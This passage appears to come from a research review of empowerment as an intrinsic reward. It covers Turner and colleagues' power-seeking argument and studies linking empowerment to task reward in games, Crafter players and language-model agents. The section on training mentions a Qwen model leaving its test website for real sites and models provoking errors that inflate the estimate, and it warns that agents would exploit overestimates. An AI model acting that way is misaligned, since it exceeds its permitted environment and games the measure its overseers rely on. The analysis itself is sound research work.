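The symmetry argument works by swapping rewards. Suppose an agent can go left to one dead end, or right to a junction that leads to two more, and only the reward at the dead end it reaches counts. If a reward function makes the left dead end the best, swapping that dead end's reward with either one on the right makes going right optimal. With independent random rewards, each of the three dead ends is equally likely to be the best, so going right is optimal two-thirds of the time.

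An agent that seeks empowerment also goes right, because the junction has 1 bit of empowerment and the dead end on the left has none. If it never learns the rewards, it has no reason to prefer either dead end after the junction, so it reaches the best of the three only one time in three, as often as if it had chosen at random at the start. If it learns the rewards at the junction, it reaches the best one two times in three. The options therefore help only if the agent receives the task in time and then uses them.

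Turner and colleagues argue that an agent that already knows its reward function and acts optimally for it will usually pass through states with many options. It doesn't follow that an agent that seeks out those states will do well at the task. The optimal agent keeps its options open because one of them leads to high reward, and it gives up the others at the end.

Turner and colleagues consider all the ways to assign rewards to states. They use "most reward functions" to mean at least half of the assignments produced by swapping rewards between states, not most of the tasks people set. Designers don't choose tasks at random from that collection. When they train an agent to leave a maze, they deliberately put the reward in a state that ends the episode, so the optimal policy is to go there and lose every option.

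## How researchers have tested the link to external reward

To confirm that empowerment steers an agent towards a task, a researcher would have to change only the agent's empowerment signal and find that the agent then does better at the task. The improvement should disappear when the researcher replaces the signal with a similar one unrelated to control. The researcher should also fix the horizon, the sensed variables and the weight of the signal before seeing any task scores. None of the studies below meets all three conditions.

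Researchers have used three designs. In a *correlation study*, they record how agents or people behave, estimate empowerment from the recordings and compare it with the reward each agent or person earned. This takes little work, because researchers can test many measures on the same recordings. It can show whether empowerment and reward are correlated, but not that an agent would earn more by seeking empowerment, since the agents in the recordings were usually pursuing something else.

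In a *pre-training study*, the agent first learns from empowerment alone. The researchers then either score it on a task straight away, as Ji and colleagues did with achievements in Crafter, or let it continue learning with the task's reward. If it does better than an agent without pre-training, the pre-training must be the cause, though pre-training on some other signal might have helped just as much.

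In a *bonus study*, researchers compare an agent that receives an empowerment bonus on top of the external reward with one that receives only the external reward. They can also withdraw the bonus late in training to check that the agent still does the task well. This design can show that the bonus speeds up learning, but it gives little evidence that empowerment alone would lead the agent to do the task, because the external reward guides much of the agent's behaviour once the agent has found it.

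### Recorded play in four video games

*Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020) is an early correlation study that used three Atari games and Minecraft. In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to remove blocks. In *Seaquest*, the player controls a submarine that fights off sharks and rescues divers. Rewards are rare in the third Atari game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. The task in Minecraft was to collect wood.

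The researchers recorded seven agents in each Atari game. One did nothing, one acted at random, and one learned from the task reward. The other four were two kinds of curious agent, each trained once with the task reward and once without it. In Minecraft, the researchers left out one kind of curious agent and recorded only five agents. The recordings cover each agent's whole lifetime, 100 million frames in an Atari game and 12 million in Minecraft.

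To estimate empowerment, the researchers shrank every frame to 8 by 8 pixels with four brightness levels, and treated frames that then looked identical as the same state. They counted how often each action led from one state to another, and used the counts to compute each agent's effective empowerment one step ahead.

The table shows how empowerment correlated with task reward. The last column gives the correlation recalculated from the published scores, excluding the agent that did nothing.

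| Environment | Agents | Correlation with task reward | Without the idle agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 7 | 0.48 | −0.32 |
| Seaquest | 7 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 7 | 0.00 | −0.33 |
| Minecraft | 5 | 0.59 | Unclear |

The idle agent matters so much because it scored zero on both measures everywhere. Without it, the average correlation in the three Atari games falls from 0.36 to about −0.04, and only Seaquest still shows a positive link. (In Minecraft, the other four agents earned between 0.0011 and 0.0013 per step, and these rounded figures are too close together for a useful calculation.)

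With seven agents, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so Matusch and colleagues present the separate figures only for exploration. Their main result is a combined correlation of 0.41, which is the average of the four separate correlations weighted by the number of agents. It is significant across all 26 pairs of agent and environment, but the same agents appear in several environments, so the pairs are not fully independent. The entropy of the frames an agent saw and information gain had stronger combined correlations with task reward, at 0.54 and 0.49.

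The individual scores show why the link is weak. In Breakout, the random agent had the highest empowerment, 0.40 nats, but earned only about a twentieth of the best agent's reward. Nearly every action moves the paddle, so an agent exerts control by moving it at random, whether or not it hits the ball. In Montezuma's Revenge, a curious agent had the highest empowerment but earned almost no reward, while the most successful agent had about half as much empowerment.

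This way of counting can also include random changes as if the agent controlled them. Suppose an agent tries four different actions, once each, from the same frame in Seaquest. If sharks appear in different places each time, all four next frames will differ. Each frame then seems to identify the action the agent took, so the estimate is 2 bits even if the actions had no effect.

### People who choose their own goals

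Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, let 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play a slightly simplified version of Crafter for up to 20 minutes. The players had no instructions about what to achieve and saw no score. The researchers later counted how many of the game's achievements each player had unlocked.

For comparison, the researchers trained one agent to seek novelty, one to seek varied states and one to unlock achievements, with 13 training runs for each. They also included an agent that acted at random but stayed idle about as often as the people did.

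They described each state by what the player was facing, what was in the inventory, and any recent increase in health, food, water or energy. From each player's own experience, they estimated what every action would do in every state, and treated the result of an untried action as completely unpredictable. They then used the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to calculate each state's one-step potential empowerment, and added up the values for all states.

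Human players with higher total empowerment had significantly higher achievement scores. Higher entropy in the states that players visited was also associated with significantly higher scores, but higher information gain was not. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising throughout. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that agents might do best to seek variety early and control later.

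The correlation is hard to interpret because empowerment is summed over states. A player who has found 40 situations with 1 bit of control each scores 40 bits, while one who has found 10 scores 10 bits, even though both had the same amount of control in each situation. The total therefore partly measures how much of the game a player has discovered. Players could also stop early, and those who played longer had more time both to find new situations and to unlock achievements. The researchers do not appear to have tested whether empowerment still predicts achievements among people who played for equally long or visited equally varied states.

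The measure also overlaps with the score. Collecting stone for the first time counts as an achievement, and it also changes the player's inventory, which opens up new states to add to the total. Some correlation would therefore be likely even if players had no interest in control.

Results from the trained agents suggest that empowerment is not enough for success. The agent that learned from achievements reached a similar total to the novelty-seeking agent but did better on most of the scores. The researchers did not train any agent on empowerment itself.

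### Language models on websites and in customer service

If empowerment reliably correlated with reward, researchers could use it to measure an agent's general ability without writing tasks. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests this idea on agents in which a language model reads a text description of its surroundings and replies with an action, such as clicking a link.

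Counting states doesn't work well with text, because two differently worded descriptions can refer to the same state. Song and colleagues instead train neural networks to recognise which later observation belongs with which earlier one. One score, $f$, uses the earlier observation $o$ and the agent's action $a$, and the other, $g$, uses the observation alone. If $o_+$ is what the agent really observed later, the estimate is

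$$\hat{\mathcal{E}} = \mathbb{E}\left[f(o, a, o_+) - g(o, o_+)\right].$$

The empowerment estimate is large when knowing the action makes the later observation much easier to recognise. The researchers checked the method in text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate empowerment by counting. The two methods ranked the states similarly, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94.

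The researchers then compared estimated empowerment with discounted reward on two established benchmarks. In WebArena, agents carry out tasks on websites modelled on real ones, and in τ-bench, they use software tools to help customers. Discounted reward is higher when an agent finishes a task in fewer steps.

| Benchmark | Part | Models | Empowerment and reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | GitLab, Reddit, Shopping Admin | 4 in each | Correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 |
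| WebArena | Shopping | 4 | No clear relationship |
| WebArena | All four parts together | 16 pairs | Rank correlation of 0.39 |
| τ-bench | Airline | 3 | Same ranking |
| τ-bench | Retail | 3 | Opposite direction |
| τ-bench | Both parts together | 6 pairs | Rank correlation of 0.71 |

The high correlations are weak evidence because each comes from only four models. The airline result is also weak evidence, since three models would be in the same order on both measures one time in six by chance. With 16 pairs, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so 0.39 is too low. The combined figure for τ-bench probably comes mostly from the difference between its two parts, since empowerment and reward were negatively correlated within one of them.

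On Reddit, the link between estimated empowerment and reward would have been weaker if the researchers had counted only completed tasks instead of using discounted reward. OpenAI's o3 completed 18 of 105 tasks and GPT-4o completed 15 of 106, but o3 took more steps and had a lower discounted reward. It also had the lowest estimated empowerment of the three OpenAI models in the test.

In the Shopping part, GPT-4o had higher estimated empowerment than the smaller GPT-4o-mini (0.69 bits versus 0.50) but completed fewer tasks (24 versus 29). Song and colleagues suggest that these tasks depended on reasoning about prices, so further control over the website no longer helped.

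The study's main strength is that it also tests five simpler measures, including the variety of the agent's actions and the number of different states it visited. On WebArena, the best of these had a rank correlation of 0.16 with reward. On τ-bench, the entropy of visited states correlated with reward at −0.71, because weaker models wandered more. Empowerment did better than all five on both benchmarks, although there were too few models to rule out chance.

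### Skill as a common cause

A skilled agent is likely to have both more control and more reward. Song and colleagues lowered their agents' skill by removing the instruction to reason step by step. Estimated empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, and reward fell too. Both measures fell because the agents had become worse at planning, not because they had become less interested in control.

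Effective empowerment tracks skill in this kind of study because the program that estimates it doesn't know the agent's goal. Suppose an agent has to reach a randomly chosen cell in an open grid. If a competent agent first steps to the right, its goal is probably on the right and it will probably end up there, so its first action carries information about a later state. An incompetent agent's first step gives much less information about where it will end up.

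The measure therefore rises with an agent's ability to reach the goals people give it, even if the agent never seeks control for its own sake. This makes the measure a reasonable candidate for a test of ability. For the same reason, the correlation gives almost no evidence about what an agent would do if empowerment were its reward.

Prior experience could have a similar effect in the Crafter study, where 54% of the adults and 77% of the children had played Minecraft before. These players may have known from the start that tools can be made from wood, which would help them find new situations and unlock achievements.

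The games used in these tests also tend to reward what empowerment already favours, which is survival and gathering. Crafter rewards players for collecting resources and making tools, the Minecraft task rewards them for collecting wood, and in most of these games a player has to stay alive to earn more. An agent's success in them therefore doesn't show that it would also do well in a maze where the task is to leave.

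### Why a correlation can disappear in training

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* explains how a signal can go with exploration under one policy and still fail to produce it when an agent is trained on it. The example concerns a common way to estimate empowerment, in which a program compares each outcome with outcomes from all over the agent's recent experience instead of only those possible from its current state. The result is an estimate of

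$$I(S, A; S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid S, A).$$

The first term is large if the agent has visited many different states, so agents that explore more tend to score higher. But the program calculates this term once for a whole batch of experience, so every step in the batch gets the same value and no single action earns credit for leading somewhere new. An agent can raise its reward for a particular step only through the second term, by going where outcomes are easy to predict.

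Suppose an agent visits 32 states equally often. The result of each action is certain in four of them and has 2 bits of uncertainty in the other 28. The first term is 5 bits, so a step earns 5 bits in a predictable state and 3 bits elsewhere, or 3.25 bits on average. The agent learns to stay in the four predictable states, but the first term then falls to 2 bits, and so does the reward for every step. The agent now explores less and earns less than at the start, although each change in its behaviour looked like an improvement. Belikov derives this failure from the formula and doesn't report an experiment on it.

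Training could similarly worsen some of the behaviour seen in the language-model study. In the Reddit tasks, Qwen2.5-32B left the test website in 40% of its attempts and visited real websites instead, which gave it high estimated empowerment but didn't help with its tasks. In the retail part of τ-bench, smaller models made up invalid tool calls, and the many different error messages that resulted also raised the estimate. While empowerment is only a measurement, such cases weaken its correlation with external reward. If agents were trained to maximise it, they would have an incentive to leave the website or provoke errors more often.

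Estimates of mutual information can be wrong. Song and colleagues obtained an average of −0.11 bits when an agent typed wrong passwords, although true mutual information can't be negative. They attribute this to the approximation. An agent that maximises such an estimate will look for situations where the estimate is too high, as well as situations where the agent has more control.

### Training on empowerment first

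*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* avoids both the correlation problem and most of the estimation problem. The agents learn in a grid world with known dynamics, so the researchers can calculate empowerment exactly. They first train an agent to seek cells with high empowerment, then give it a goal cell to reach. They compare how fast it learns to reach the goal with how fast an agent without this pre-training does.

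To avoid choosing a single horizon, they use *discounted empowerment*, which adds up the values for all horizons and gives less weight to longer ones:

$$\mathcal{E}_\lambda(s) = \sum_{k=0}^{H} \lambda^k\, \mathcal{E}_{k+1}(s).$$

Here $H$ is the episode length. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.95 in all experiments, though its exact value made little difference. Pre-training with a single fixed horizon helped less if the horizon was very short or too long. With a horizon of 32 steps, nearly all cells scored the same.

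The researchers tested pre-training with four learning algorithms. For the two simpler ones, REINFORCE and a basic actor-critic method, they trained agents on every possible goal cell, with 835 runs for each algorithm. Pre-training clearly sped up learning with both. For the two more advanced ones, DQN and PPO, the agent saw an image of the grid and received a new random goal in each episode. DQN learned somewhat faster and reached a better final result with pre-training, but there was no clear benefit for PPO.

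The researchers suggest that pre-training makes learning less erratic, and that advanced algorithms gain less because they already have ways to do this. That fits the results, but it also suggests that the benefit might be smaller in practice, where designers usually choose an advanced algorithm. The researchers expect the benefit to grow in larger worlds, where exploration is harder, but they tested only grids. They also compare how much experience the agents need after pre-training, without counting the pre-training itself.

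One comparison helps to separate the effects of seeking control and using it. Some agents learned to move to highly empowered cells, while others followed the capacity-achieving action distribution in each cell. Both learned faster than agents that started from scratch, but those that sought empowered cells did best. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that potential empowerment can prepare an agent for later tasks.

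The agents may have benefited simply from waiting near the centre, which shortens the average journey to a random goal. Seeking empowerment is one way to get there, but the study didn't include agents pre-trained on novelty, varied states, or a reward for being close to the centre.

### Empowerment as a bonus

Studies that add empowerment to the reward as a bonus can test more realistic tasks, but their designers make more choices with the task in mind. For example, in one grid world from *Leveraging Empowerment to Model Tool Use in Reinforcement Learning*, by Rasheed, Polani and Catenacci Volpi, a robot has to bring a can to a waste bin. It can push the can, or fetch a picker and carry the can with that. The quickest way is to use the picker, which takes 15 steps. The robot receives a penalty of 1 for every step until the can is in the bin, plus a bonus equal to empowerment multiplied by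 a weight $\beta$.

Rasheed and colleagues call one version of the bonus *object empowerment*. It uses only the can's position as the sensed variable and counts only what the robot can do with the tool. They choose the can because the task requires the robot to move it, so the bonus gives the robot knowledge of which object matters and that a tool can help with it. If this robot learns faster than one without a bonus, that knowledge may be part of the reason.

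A fairer comparison would give a second robot the same knowledge in a simpler form, such as a small bonus for touching the can with the picker. If that robot learned equally fast, there would be little reason to calculate empowerment. Another comparison would keep the empowerment bonus but calculate it for an object unrelated to the task. If the robot still learned as fast, the benefit would not come from control over the can.

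The weight of the bonus creates a similar problem, because tuning it for each task can make a weak signal look useful. Massari and colleagues, for example, adjusted it separately for each of their three tasks. One solution is to give every competing signal the same number of trial settings. A stricter one is to choose the settings on some tasks and report results only for others.

Removing the empowerment bonus before training ends would show whether the agent has learned the task or still depends on being rewarded for control. In the robot-lifting experiments of Dai and colleagues, the weight on empowerment increased during training, so their results don't show how the robots would have behaved once the bonus was removed.

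### Controls that would separate the explanations

The table lists comparisons that could rule out the main alternative explanations.

| Comparison | Alternative explanation that it tests | Studies that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler measures from the same recordings | Empowerment only reflects varied behaviour | Matusch and colleagues; Lidayan and colleagues; Song and colleagues |
| Another intrinsic reward, such as novelty | Any reward for exploring would help | Massari and colleagues; Dai and colleagues; Ji and colleagues |
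| A matched random bonus | Any uneven reward would help | None of the studies in this table |
| Tasks that require giving up options | The tasks happen to favour empowered states | Catenacci Volpi and Polani |

A *matched random bonus* has the same range of values as empowerment but is unrelated to control. On the walled 5 by 5 grid, for example, a researcher could randomly shuffle the 25 one-step empowerment scores among the cells. If agents learned equally fast with the shuffled scores, the benefit would come from having some extra reward and not from empowerment.

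Shuffling also makes the scores change more abruptly from one cell to the next, which could make them harder to learn from. The researcher could therefore add a second version that keeps the high scores together but moves them to a corner. Empowerment would have to do better than both versions over many goals to show that it rewards the right places.

Tasks that require an agent to give up options test the link in cases where empowerment and external reward conflict. Catenacci Volpi and Polani's tunnel experiment showed how heavily the task had to be weighted before the agent would give up its options, but it didn't test whether empowerment helped the agent learn.

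Existing data from the pre-training study could answer part of that question. The study trained agents on every possible goal cell but reports the results together. Splitting them by the empowerment of the goal cell would show whether pre-training also helps when the goal is in a dead end, or whether faster learning for central goals outweighs slower learning for the others.
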